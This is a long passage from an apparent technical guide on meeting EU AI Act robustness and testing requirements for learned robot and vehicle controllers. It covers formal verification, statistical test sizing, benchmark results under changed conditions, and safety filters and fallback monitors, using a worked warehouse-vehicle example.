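Suppose the vehicle's camera network classifies all 1,000 noisy copies of an image as "person", with σ = 0.25 and colour values from 0 to 1. If p were only 0.993, a unanimous result would occur about once in 1,000 attempts. The engineer can therefore use p = 0.993 with 99.9% confidence and gets R = 0.25 × 2.46, or about 0.61. This covers a large change to one colour value, but if the change is spread evenly over the three million values of a large image, each can move by less than a tenth of one brightness step.

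The method works for any network the engineer can run, whatever its size. But the guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so the vehicle has to use that classifier in operation. With 50 decisions a second and 1,000 noisy copies for each, the network would have to run 50,000 times a second. Using fewer copies makes the vote less certain, and the vehicle then needs a rule for ties. The noise also usually reduces accuracy somewhat. The method proves only local robustness, so the engineer needs a separate argument about the vehicle's motion.

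Two tools in VNN-COMP use *conformal prediction*, another probabilistic method. They run the network on random samples from the perturbation set and calculate a range that contains the output for a new random sample with a chosen probability. This also scales to larger networks, but it would probably miss a one-in-a-million input that an attacker is looking for.

### Conditions outside the proof

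The warehouse vehicle's proof assumes a sensor error of at most 0.2 m, so it does not cover the missing echo that the sensor reports as 30 m. The vehicle can therefore hit someone even though every calculation in the proof is correct.

For cameras, even defining the right perturbation set is hard. Fog lowers the contrast of distant objects more than near ones, and glare wipes out one part of the image. Neither resembles a small, independent change to each pixel. A set that let every pixel vary enough to include thick fog would also include images in which a person in the scene has vanished, so no network could satisfy the specification.

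The indoor camera tasks in VNN-COMP start from physical movement, which is more realistic. Their proposers calculated how each pixel changes as the camera moves and used its lowest and highest values as bounds. But the movements are only around 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees, while a loose bracket could let the camera slip by 1 mm, a hundred times as far.

Another approach is to use a second neural network to generate the images. For one group of 60 tasks, researchers joined an image generator to a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 tasks, with 59 proofs. This seems the most promising way to describe weather and lighting, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator never learned to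 produce images of low sun on a wet runway, the proof excludes those conditions without warning.

The model of the machine can be wrong too. On a wet floor that halves the vehicle's braking to 1 m/s², the stopping distance from 2 m/s is 2.4 m instead of 1.4 m. At a measured distance of 3.0 m, only 2.3 m is available for stopping, so the vehicle could stop 0.4 m from the person. The proof that the network never commands more than 2 m/s remains valid, but the safety claim fails. The claim also fails on a dry floor if the person walks towards the vehicle at 1.5 m/s, because they cover 1.8 m during the 1.2 s it needs to stop and the spare distance is only 0.9 m.

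Changing an assumption about timing can reverse a verification result. In one problem that Sasaki and colleagues describe, a controller has to swing a pendulum into a permitted range within half a second. Three tools modelled the controller as acting every 0.05 s and proved that it succeeds. The fourth modelled the same network and pendulum, but with the controller acting continuously, and found a case in which it fails.

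Finally, many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues warn that a counterexample very close to the limit can appear or disappear depending on how the software performs the calculation. The engineer can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter limit than the machine needs. The proof also applies only to the network that was verified, not to a version compressed to fit a cheaper chip.

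### Which parts of Article 15 a proof supports

Proofs are strongest against the adversarial examples in Article 15(5), because they cover every input in a specified set, including the worst one an attacker could find there. They also make the distinction between accidents and attacks less important. For example, if a network provably reads a speed limit correctly whatever covers a patch of a certain size on the sign, the origin of a sticker within that patch doesn't matter. Most image proofs instead cover small changes to every pixel, which is a better model of an attacker who can alter the digital image than of one who puts a sticker on the sign.

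A proof can fully cover an item on the provider's list of errors and faults under Article 15(4), such as a distance error of up to 0.2 m, but it cannot show that the list is complete. It also cannot show that a system is "as resilient as possible", because a better sensor or a lower top speed might have been feasible. Similarly, a proof gives a precise level of robustness, but the provider still has to justify that level as "appropriate" under Article 15(1).

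The stopping-distance proof partly supports compliance with the duty to perform "consistently" throughout the lifecycle. It covers every measured distance from 1 m upwards, which no set of test drives can do, but it holds only while the brakes can still decelerate the vehicle at 2 m/s². Retraining the network invalidates the proof, although the provider can run the verifier again on the new version.

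Proofs help less with data poisoning. A verifier examines the finished network, so its result holds even if someone tampered with the training data. But a poisoned network may behave normally until it receives a particular trigger, which may well lie outside the perturbation set. Backup plans, and feedback loops in systems that keep learning, require other evidence.

Engineers who want a recognised procedure can use the ISO/IEC 24029 series of international standards. Its second part, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness. A third part, on statistical methods, is still a draft, and ISO members finished voting on it in April 2026. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted the first part, an overview of existing methods, as *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*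 (2023), and have started work on adopting the second. Following these documents does not by itself create a presumption of conformity.

With a proof, the provider can state a guarantee and its exact assumptions in the instructions that Article 13 requires, in addition to listing the tested conditions. For the warehouse vehicle, one assumption is that the brakes slow it by at least 2 m/s every second, which a buyer can measure on their own floor.

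## Testing and how much evidence it gives

Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system even if they have a mathematical proof about it. Under Article 9(8) (reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website), providers must test the system before sale at the latest, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". For the warehouse vehicle, the metric could be the smallest distance it leaves to a person, and the threshold could be that fewer than 1 in 1,000 approaches come closer than half a metre. "No collisions during testing" would not be a probabilistic threshold, because it sets no limit on the failure rate.

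The provider needs to fix the thresholds beforehand so that it can't choose afterwards which results count. Suppose a controller falls slightly short of each of 20 thresholds, and each test independently has a 5% chance of passing it by luck. A provider who could choose which results to count would have at least one pass to report 64% of the time.

Testing also has to help the provider find the right risk management measures, so it should start during development. A provider who tests only the finished vehicle may learn too late that it needs better brakes.

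### A test programme for the warehouse vehicle

A reasonable programme for a learned controller has five steps:

1. Define the operating conditions. These could be dry concrete floors, speeds up to 2 m/s, loads up to 500 kg, and adults who stand or walk in the aisles.
2. Sample scenarios at random from those conditions, in the proportions expected in use. Each scenario fixes details such as the load, the brake wear and where the person is.
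3. Add sensor faults and disturbances, such as distance errors, late readings, a missing echo or a wet patch.
4. Search for failures in simulation. An optimisation program keeps changing the scenario in whatever direction brings the vehicle closer to the person.
5. Confirm the results on hardware, with dummies in place of people. The engineer repeats a random selection of the simulated scenarios and all of the worst ones.

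The search in step 4 is useful because faults can combine. Suppose the vehicle brakes to a halt from 2 m/s when a person is 2.8 m away. With worn brakes that slow it by 1.2 m/s every second, it stops 0.73 m from the person. With good brakes but a reaction time of 0.4 s instead of 0.2 s, it stops 1.0 m away. With both faults, it stops 0.33 m away and breaks the half-metre rule. An engineer who tested each fault separately would have passed the vehicle. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since six quantities with ten settings each give a million scenarios.

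A search can show that a failure exists, but the engineer needs the random samples from step 2 to estimate how often it will happen.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose that each trial fails with probability *p* and that the trials are independent. The probability that *n* trials all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

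(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a test of n approaches would finish without a failure less than 5% of the time. To support the threshold of 1 in 1,000, the vehicle therefore has to complete 3,000 approaches without a failure. At two approaches a minute, this takes 25 hours. A threshold of 1 in a million would take 25,000 hours, or nearly three years.

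The same rule applies to hours of operation. To show fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, a provider needs about 3 million failure-free hours, which would take a single vehicle running nonstop some 340 years. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours. If the provider retrains the controller to correct that failure, the count, strictly speaking, restarts at zero, because the earlier hours belong to a different controller.

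The bound also applies only to the conditions that the trials sampled. If the vehicle approaches the same dummy on the same floor 3,000 times, the provider learns a great deal about how it behaves in that setup but much less about how it would behave in other warehouses.

### Ways to shorten the test

No provider will wait 340 years. There are several ways to get to 3 million hours sooner, and each depends on an assumption that the provider has to defend:

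| Method | Effect on the 3 million hours | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet | 1,000 vehicles need 3,000 hours each, about four months without a break | The vehicles share one controller, and their sites resemble those of future customers |
| Accelerated scenarios | If a vehicle meets a person every 10 minutes and a test of one meeting takes 10 seconds, 50,000 hours are enough | Nothing dangerous builds up between meetings, such as dirt on the sensor |
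| Prior evidence | 2 million failure-free hours with an earlier model leave 1 million | The new model is at least as safe as the old one |
| Simulation | 1,000 computers, each running ten times faster than real time, need 300 hours | The simulator matches reality |

Testing the fleet before sale would mean driving 1,000 unproven vehicles near people. Prior evidence is weaker for learned controllers than for most machines, because retraining can change their behaviour in situations where nobody intended a change.

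*Importance sampling* helps with failures that have a rare but known trigger. Suppose the echo disappears for a second in 1 of every 10,000 approaches, and the vehicle comes too close in one out of five of those cases. Ordinary testing would produce such a failure about once in 50,000 approaches. The engineer instead simulates 1,000 approaches and removes the echo in half of them. If 100 of those 500 fail, the estimated failure rate is 100/500 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 50,000.

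This estimate is accurate only if the figure of 1 in 10,000 is. If dusty sensors lose the echo ten times as often, the vehicle will fail ten times as often. Importance sampling also does little to reveal failures that nobody suspects. Even if the other 500 approaches all go well, they show only that fewer than 0.6% of ordinary approaches fail.

The match between simulator and reality is the most important assumption, because most of the easily gathered evidence depends on it. An engineer can check it by running the same scenarios in simulation and on hardware and counting how often only the real vehicle fails. If this never happens in 300 pairs, the 3/n rule puts the rate of such mismatches below 1%. Even a million simulated runs without a failure then show only that the real failure rate is below about 1%, unless the engineer has other reasons to trust the simulator, such as detailed measurements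 of the brakes. The engineer can lower this bound with more hardware runs, but not with more computing power.

### What happens when conditions change

Recent experiments on robots show how much performance can depend on conditions that ordinary benchmarks keep constant. Most test *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

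*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such models on LIBERO, an existing set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects. It changed one factor at a time: the camera's position, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image quality, or the layout of the objects. *DIVA* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, reports that it has 10,030 task variants and that each evaluation runs every variant once. Each kind of change has more than 1,000 variants, so chance could explain differences of about 3 percentage points, but not the large ones in the table below.

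The table shows success rates in per cent. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and UniVLA. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested the newer π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports results for its own controller, which also learns to predict how the scene will change.

| Controller | No change | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Light | Background | Image noise | Layout |
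|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97 | 60 | 37 | 82 | 86 | 92 | 77 | 77 |
| π0 | 94 | 16 | 7 | 61 | 80 | 79 | 79 | 70 |
| UniVLA | 95 | 4 | 50 | 72 | 59 | 80 | 25 | 34 |
| π0.5 | 97 | 71 | 75 | 86 | 97 | 96 | 87 | 86 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98 | 64 | 38 | 84 | 95 | 94 | 84 | 75 |
| ΔWAM | 98 | 61 | 96 | 91 | 87 | 94 | 96 | 58 |

Without changes, all six controllers succeed in 94 to 98% of attempts, but when the camera moves, UniVLA succeeds in 4% and π0.5 in 71%. A buyer who saw only the results without changes could easily think the controllers interchangeable. Newer controllers are clearly better overall but still have individual weak points. In an extreme case, the controller in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) succeeds in about 89% of attempts and loses less than 2 percentage points to changes in wording, lighting, background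 or image noise, but falls to 9.8% when the camera moves.

Engineers can also use separate results for each kind of change to work out what to fix. OpenVLA-OFT has a second camera on the robot's wrist. When Fei and colleagues moved the main camera, the original model succeeded in 60% of attempts, but a version without the wrist camera succeeded in only 17%.

A small drop can be misleading too. OpenVLA-OFT lost only 16 points when the wording changed, so Fei and colleagues tried leaving the instruction blank. On one of the four groups of tasks, the controller did about as well as before. When they named a different target, for example tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to go for the original object. The controller had coped with new wording largely by ignoring the instruction, so the small drop was not evidence of robustness as a buyer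 would understand it.

### Why one score is not enough

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to perform "consistently", and Wang, Rao and colleagues' results are a good reason not to rely on one high benchmark score as evidence of this. The six controllers they tested differed by 1.58 points under normal conditions, but by 14.62 points when averaged over six visual and physical changes, and by 31.08 points on a separate test with reworded instructions. Only three of the six evaluations fully met the team's standard for following the published procedures, but for those three the differences were still 1.36, 14.62 and 23.10 points.

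An average over several kinds of change is better, but it still hides the weak points, and it can be wrong. *ΔWAM* reports an overall success rate of 87.8% for its controller under changed conditions, compared with 85.7% for π0.5. Weighting the separate results by the numbers of variants in *DIVA* gives only 82.8% for the ΔWAM controller and 85.6% for π0.5. An assessor who had only the two reported totals would have ranked the controllers in the wrong order.

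*RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined individual runs. It used four simulated kitchen tasks that Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 could usually complete, each with 20 starting situations. The controller attempted every situation once under normal conditions and once under each of 12 changes, for 1,040 runs in all. The researchers set three levels of severity for each kind of change beforehand, without looking at how the controller performed. Each changed run was otherwise identical to the normal run from the same situation, including the random numbers the controller used.

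The success rate under normal conditions was 73.8%. Blurring the images reduced it to 55.0%, 22.5% and finally zero. Turning the camera by up to 2 degrees left the success rate unchanged but altered the outcome of 8 of the 80 runs, with four new failures and four new successes. For a robot that works near people, the new failures matter even if the new successes offset them in the total.

Larger changes did not always reduce performance more. Turning the camera by up to 6 degrees reduced performance by 18.8 points, compared with 13.8 points for turns of up to 10 degrees. The difference is only four runs out of 80 and may be due to chance. Still, an engineer should not test only the largest camera movement and assume smaller ones are safe.

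Nearly all of these results come from simulation, and the few tests on real robots are small. *ΔWAM* reports one in which π0.5's average progress on a task with cooking ingredients fell from 0.73 to 0.10 (out of 1) when the researchers replaced the tabletop background. In simulation, new backgrounds had lowered π0.5's score by about one point out of 100. This comparison proves little, because the tasks and training differed and each real-world figure comes from three attempts, but it is a good reason not to copy a simulated figure into the instructions for a real machine.

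*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports 30 attempts per task on a real robot, with the camera in positions not used in training. Its method succeeded in all 30 attempts on a task with a laptop lid but in only 14 on a task with a headphone stand. Robustness to camera position therefore also depends on the task. By the 3/n rule, even the perfect result is compatible with a failure rate of one in ten.

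None of these scores measures safety. Wang, Rao and colleagues warn against using their scores to justify unsupervised operation of a physical robot, because the scores leave out how hard a robot hits something and how close people are. For example, an arm may hit someone while successfully picking up a bowl, or fail to pick it up without harming anyone. The provider of the warehouse vehicle should therefore measure the vehicle's distance from people and report the results separately for each condition and severity, with the number of runs.

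### What an auditor needs from a test report

A test produces observations, and someone else has to judge whether they support the provider's claim. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, from October 2026, sets out requirements for this judgement. The researchers screened 2,890 publications, kept 74, and derived 43 requirements from them. They invited 1,720 people with relevant experience to rate the requirements and analysed 128 valid responses. About 81% of the ratings were favourable. In response to comments, the researchers added a 44th requirement, on components from other companies.

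For a test report, the most useful requirements come down to these items:

- The claim itself: what must remain acceptable, under which disturbances, and by which criterion.
- The versions of the system, the model, the data and the test tools, with the tools' main settings.
- The conditions that the provider left out, and why.
- The findings, including failures that remain unresolved.
- Anything the auditor could not inspect, such as a vision network bought from another company, and how this limits the conclusion.
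- The changes after which someone has to repeat the assessment.

The study also warns against accepting a countermeasure as evidence in itself. If a provider trained its network on blurred images, for example, the auditor needs test results on blurred images from before and after that training.

Agreement in a survey does not show that the requirements work. About four-fifths of the respondents had less than three years' experience assessing robustness, or none. Nobody has yet evaluated the full set of requirements in real audits. They make a sensible checklist, but there is no evidence so far that auditors who use it find more problems.

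### A sample robustness statement

With invented test results, the provider of the warehouse vehicle could write:

- System: vehicle model W1 with controller version 3.2, and the distance sensor and brakes listed in the technical documentation.
- Claim: when the vehicle approaches a person who is standing still, it comes closer than 0.5 m in fewer than 1 in 1,000 approaches, with 95% confidence.
- Operating conditions: dry, level concrete, speeds up to 2 m/s, loads up to 500 kg, and brakes that slow the vehicle by at least 2 m/s every second.
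- Disturbances: distance errors of up to 0.2 m in either direction, and reaction times of up to 0.2 s.
- Threshold, set before testing: no failure in 3,000 hardware approaches drawn at random from these conditions.
- Result: no failure in 3,000 approaches, with three vehicles in four warehouses. The smallest distance was 0.81 m.
- Known failure: when the sensor loses the echo, it reports 30 m and the vehicle does not slow down. In simulation, the vehicle came too close in 100 of 500 approaches with a one-second loss.
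- Not covered: lost echoes, wet floors, and people who walk towards the vehicle.
- Repeat the tests after any change to the controller, sensor or brakes.

An assessor can check each line by comparing the version numbers, confirming the date of the threshold, redoing the 3/n calculation, measuring the braking, and repeating a few approaches from the test log.

They should also object that the test programme assumed adults who stand or walk, but the claim covers only those who stand still. A second objection is that if a vehicle meets a person every ten minutes, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 encounters would still allow about one failure a week in continuous use. The provider could answer the second objection with the stopping-distance proof, and use the hardware tests mainly to show that the brakes, delays and sensor errors stay within the limits that the proof assumes. But neither the proof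 nor the tests help when the echo is missing. The provider knows about that failure, and a warning in the statement will not satisfy Article 9 if a second sensor could feasibly stop the vehicle.

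## Fallbacks, monitors and safety filters

Most real controllers are too large for a complete proof, and no provider can test every situation. Article 15(4) lets providers achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. An engineer can therefore leave the learned controller unverified and surround it with a simpler component small enough to prove correct. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the learned controller's authority, because the controller remains as hard to verify as before.

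The engineer doesn't need to understand the network to do this, and the proof about the surrounding component stays valid when the provider retrains the network. The approach does reduce performance somewhat. Ullrich and colleagues note that replacing an AI with a traditional system at safety thresholds works for many kinds of AI but restricts what the AI can do.

A second copy of the same network would be a poor backup, because it would compute the same wrong speed from the same input. According to *GURU* (2026), the main concern about simultaneous failures in nuclear plants is software faults shared by identical copies, and the established defence is to use components of different design.

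### The simplex design

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the *simplex* design as a high-performance controller without any safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it was running. It has since spread to flight control and spacecraft.

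Before each command takes effect, the monitor predicts the state the command would put the machine in. If the safe controller could still recover from that state, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise the safe controller takes over. Before the machine is sold, the engineer works out which states the safe controller is certain to recover from.

For the warehouse vehicle, the safe controller can simply apply the brakes. It can recover whenever the speed meets the condition from the stopping-distance proof, where *d* is the measured distance:

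0.2v + v²/4 ≤ d − 0.7

Suppose the network malfunctions and commands 2.0 m/s when the sensor measures a person 1.5 m away. The 0.2 m sensor error and the 0.5 m clearance leave only 0.8 m for stopping, but the vehicle would need 1.4 m. If the person is actually 1.3 m away, the vehicle would hit them. The monitor therefore rejects the command, and the vehicle brakes to a halt.

The engineer also needs a rule for returning control to the network. If the network regained control as soon as the inequality held again, it could violate the inequality a moment later, and the vehicle would lurch back and forth. A common solution is to wait until the inequality holds by a comfortable margin.

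### Safety filters and barrier functions

A *safety filter* changes the command as little as possible instead of discarding it. In the same situation, it solves 0.2v + v²/4 = 0.8 to find the permitted speed closest to 2.0 m/s, and cuts the speed to 1.43 m/s.

The vehicle then keeps moving towards the person. If the network goes on commanding 2.0 m/s, the permitted speed falls as the distance shrinks and reaches zero at a measured distance of 0.7 m, when the true distance is still at least 0.5 m. The brakes can follow this limit because it never falls by more than 2 m/s per second.

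The limit assumes the person stands still. To allow for someone walking towards the vehicle at 1.5 m/s, the filter would have to reserve the distance that person covers while the vehicle stops. At a measured 3 m, it would then permit only 1.5 m/s instead of the network's normal 2.0 m/s, so the vehicle would lose a quarter of its speed there even when the network works perfectly.

For machines with many moving parts, engineers often use a *control barrier function*. This is a function h of the machine's state that is positive while there is room to spare, zero at the edge of the safe region, and negative outside it. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

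dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Far from the edge, h may shrink quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate does too, so a machine that starts inside the safe region stays there, provided the model is right and a permitted command always exists. At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_net‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here u_net is the network's command and u is the command that the machine carries out.

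For the warehouse vehicle, h can be the spare distance d − 0.7 − 0.2v − v²/4, and u the acceleration. At a measured 2 m and a speed of 1 m/s, h is 0.85 m and dh/dt is −1 − 0.7u. With α = 2 per second, the condition becomes u ≤ 1. If the network asks for 1.5 m/s², the vehicle therefore accelerates at 1 m/s². With α = 1, the vehicle would already have to brake gently, at 0.21 m/s². A small α makes the filter intervene early and softly, while a large one leaves the network more freedom but leads to later, sharper corrections. (The calculation treats acceleration commands as taking effect at once.)

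*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) applies the method to a robot arm. The filter represents the gripper, wrist and forearm by five ellipsoids and the object to avoid by a sixth. Each of the five adds one barrier condition to the same optimisation, which takes at most 2.2 ms in 99% of steps on a laptop processor.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) review such methods in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* and point out several weaknesses. A valid h is hard to find for a complicated machine with limited motors. Near the edge of the safe region, the condition can switch on and off rapidly, which wears out the machinery. The optimisation may also have no solution, for example when two conditions conflict. In that case, Agarwal's implementation carries out the network's original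 command, so the arm loses protection when it may need it most. A provider would do better to combine the filter with a proven fallback, as in the simplex design.

### Results on real robots

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) reports the best results for a safety filter used near people. A robot arm took blocks from a person's hand, put a fork into a mouth (on a printed face in the measured runs), and sorted blocks while a person reached for some of them. The filter only slows or stops the arm along the path the network planned. Before each movement, it checks that the arm could still stop safely afterwards. If not, the arm carries out the last stopping movement that passed the check.

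The researchers tested four combinations of task and network, running each 30 times with the filter and 30 times without it. Every run without the filter contained a violation of the safety rules, and the arm was in violation 56% of the time. There were no violations in the runs with the filter. The arm completed the task in about 80% of runs either way.

A violation meant that the arm could have reached the person while moving with more energy than the task allowed, for example 0.265 joules for a free hand or 0.001 joules for an eye, even if no collision occurred. The guarantee assumes limits on measurement error and on how fast people move.

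On the sorting task, a filter with a control barrier function cut success to 43%, compared with 80% for braking along the path. The barrier filter pushed the arm sideways, away from the person and into positions missing from the training data, from which the network often could not recover. A filter can therefore cause distribution shift itself. Braking avoids this, but it would not move the arm out of the way of somebody who walks into it.

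Agarwal reports more modest results for a small robot arm that had to place objects while a bottle or box obstructed its path. With the filter, the arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs and completed the task in 11. Without it, the arm touched the obstacle in 11 of 16 runs and completed the task in 13. Sixteen runs are too few to measure how much the filter reduces performance, but they show that it does not prevent every contact.

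Jäger and colleagues tested the simplex design on a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. They repeatedly made the main controller steer the wrong way. In 4,000 simulated runs with the same equations as the proof, it was enough for the monitor to look one step (0.05 s) ahead. On the real robot it was not, as these totals for three fallback set-ups on three curves show:

| How far the monitor looked ahead | Interventions | Violations | Largest deviation |
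|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The equations left out wheel slip and motor delay, so the fallback took over too late. The researchers corrected this by trial and error, so the safety of the real robot depends on the hardware tests as well as the proof. By the 3/n rule, 70 interventions without a violation are still compatible with a failure rate of about 4% per intervention.

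They then let a network trained on human driving steer the robot around an urban track, with the monitor's lookahead set to 0.6 s. In three runs, the robot never strayed more than 0.41 m. The fallback intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 s, so it restricted the network very little.

### When perception misses the person

A filter can only react to people in its input. The sensor reports the missing echo as 30 m, so the filter calculates that even 10.4 m/s would be safe and allows the network's 2 m/s. The vehicle hits the person even though both components work as designed.

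Smaller perception errors can also weaken a safety filter. In Agarwal's simulations, a vision model sometimes named the wrong object, and in 6 of 624 runs the filter guarded something other than the hazard. In another simulated test, the hazard moved 5 cm but the filter's estimate of its position did not change, and the filter lost almost three quarters of its benefit. The arm disturbed the hazard in 46% of runs without a filter, 22% with the filter and the real perception system, and 18% when the filter was given the hazard's exact shape and movement. Better perception would therefore have helped, but the filter had other weaknesses.

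The usual remedy is to give the safeguard its own source of information. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the simplex idea from control to perception and recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor, which are less likely to fail together. The warehouse vehicle, for example, could use a laser scanner in addition to its camera.

If two sensors each miss 1 person in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in a million. But if thick dust blinds both in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, the combined rate is about a hundred times higher. The provider therefore has to test the sensors together in dust rather than multiply the failure rates from their data sheets.

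### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

Another safeguard is a monitor that raises an alarm when the input differs from the training data. The readings in the drivers' log for the warehouse vehicle ranged from 0.5 m to 5 m, so a simple monitor could flag every reading outside that range. It would catch the missing echo, but it would also stop the vehicle in every long, empty aisle. A better rule would flag a jump from 2.5 m to 30 m within a fiftieth of a second. However, a person stepping aside could cause the same jump, and the rule would miss a person who never produced an echo.

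Camera images need a more elaborate method. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses data from successful runs to train one small network to reproduce the outputs of another, whose random parameters never change. The two networks agree on familiar images but usually differ on unfamiliar ones, and the size of the difference is the novelty score.

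Because robots often cope with unfamiliar scenes, the researchers added a second signal, the uncertainty in the network's proposed actions. They tested different alarm rules on three simulated and two real tasks:

| Alarm rule | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals high, strict threshold | 72% | 16% |
| Both signals high, sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% |
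| Either signal high, sensitive threshold | 100% | 95% |

False alarms on this scale are a serious problem when failures are rare. If a warehouse vehicle with the middle rule would fail in 1 of 1,000 approaches, the monitor would raise about 380 false alarms for every failure it caught. At one approach every ten minutes, that is about 50 needless stops a day, and the staff would soon switch the monitor off.

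Other results are mixed. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 0.63 to 0.78 for a standard novelty detector on a real robot, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured how often a monitor gives a failed run a higher score than a successful one. In simulation, two monitors that check only the images did so in about 88% of pairs on familiar tasks but 66% on new ones. This drop matters to a provider because the monitor has to work in new situations. The researchers' own method, which reads the controller's internal activity and checks whether the task is progressing on schedule, reached 78% on six real tasks.

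*OGAM* (2026) reports much better figures for a monitor that checks which object the controller attends to. The monitor caught 87 to 100% of failures with 3 to 5% false stops. However, the test varied only the wording of the instructions, and in most of the failures the monitor missed, the robot attended to the right object but fumbled the movement.

Even a correct alarm helps only if there is something useful to do. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, restarted simulated robot runs from saved points to see what an intervention would have achieved. For one controller, only 34 of 66 failed runs contained a point from which continuing or a scripted recovery had a reasonable chance of success. They also calculated how many false alarms a user can afford if every alarm stops and resets the robot. For a perfect detector, the break-even rate is

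(failed runs / successful runs) × (cost saved per early stop / cost of a needless reset)

If 10% of runs fail and the benefit of an early stop is a fifth of the loss from a needless reset, the limit is 0.11 × 0.2, or about 2%. In the experiments, the limit was 2.0 to 3.3%, and none of the real monitors did better than never intervening.

This calculation includes lost time but not injuries, so a provider could justify accepting more false alarms for a vehicle that operates near people. The provider could also reduce the time lost to each alarm by having the vehicle slow to 0.5 m/s instead of stopping. On the present evidence, an unfamiliar-input monitor is useful alongside a safety filter but does not replace it well.

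### Proving the filter correct

A filter is usually ordinary code, and it can be very short. For the warehouse vehicle, the highest permitted speed is

v = √(0.16 + 4(d − 0.7)) − 0.4

for measured distances above 0.7 m, and zero otherwise. A programmer can prove that the code never sends a higher speed to the motors and always finishes in time. This proof would cover every command the network could ever produce, including those of a network with billions of parameters.

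Proofs about code used to take a lot of work. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, for example, took about 20 person-years. The effort is falling because language models can now write many of the machine-checkable proofs that experts used to write by hand, and a filter of a few lines is far smaller than a kernel. The engineer still has to state what the filter must guarantee, but as verification takes less work, a provider will find it harder to justify leaving a small filter unverified.

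The advantage disappears if the filter is a neural network. *FAITH* (2026) trains one for a humanoid robot and acknowledges that errors in learning leave the controller without a formal guarantee. Even an ordinary filter with a proof depends on a model of the machine, and that model was wrong for the delivery robot.

### When stopping is dangerous

Braking is a suitable fallback for a warehouse vehicle, but stopping can cause an accident with other machines. Suppose a car is travelling at 36 m/s (130 km/h) in the fast lane, with another car 30 m behind at the same speed. The first car's monitor raises an alarm, and the car brakes at 8 m/s², stopping after 81 m. The driver behind reacts after one second and brakes at 6 m/s², which requires 144 m, but only 111 m is available. A false alarm would therefore cause a crash even if the road ahead were clear.

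A self-driving car on a motorway needs a fallback that keeps driving, slows gradually and moves to the hard shoulder. This takes perhaps half a minute, during which the fallback must detect lanes and other cars without relying on whatever has just failed. An aeroplane's fallback may have to fly for an hour to reach a runway. A humanoid robot would fall over if its safety filter cut the power. In *FAITH*, the robot instead kept its balance after a light push while avoiding nearby boxes, though the researchers only demonstrated this and collected no safety statistics.

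A fallback that has to keep moving is harder to prove safe. Jäger and colleagues' fallback follows the path with a simple steering rule, and its proof tracks only two quantities, the sideways error and the heading error. Checking a single configuration still took about 100 minutes on a laptop. A fallback that changes lanes in traffic has to account for many more quantities, including what other drivers do. The fallback in a simplex design for such vehicles may not be very simple or fully verified, and the provider will have to support it with extensive testing.

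### Does the network leave the high-risk class?

A filter that prevents collisions is a safety component under the 2026 definition. But if an engineer wrote its rule, the filter is not an AI system, and only AI systems can be high-risk under the Act. If the filter also meant that the network was no longer high-risk, the vehicle might contain no high-risk AI, and only the general machinery rules would apply.

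A respectable argument supports this result. Under the AI Act, the provider determines the intended purpose, and here the network is meant to move goods efficiently while the filter is meant to protect people. If the network fails, the vehicle slows down or stops, and nobody is in danger. The Commission's draft guidelines also support this result, as they do for the laser scanner that cuts the power.

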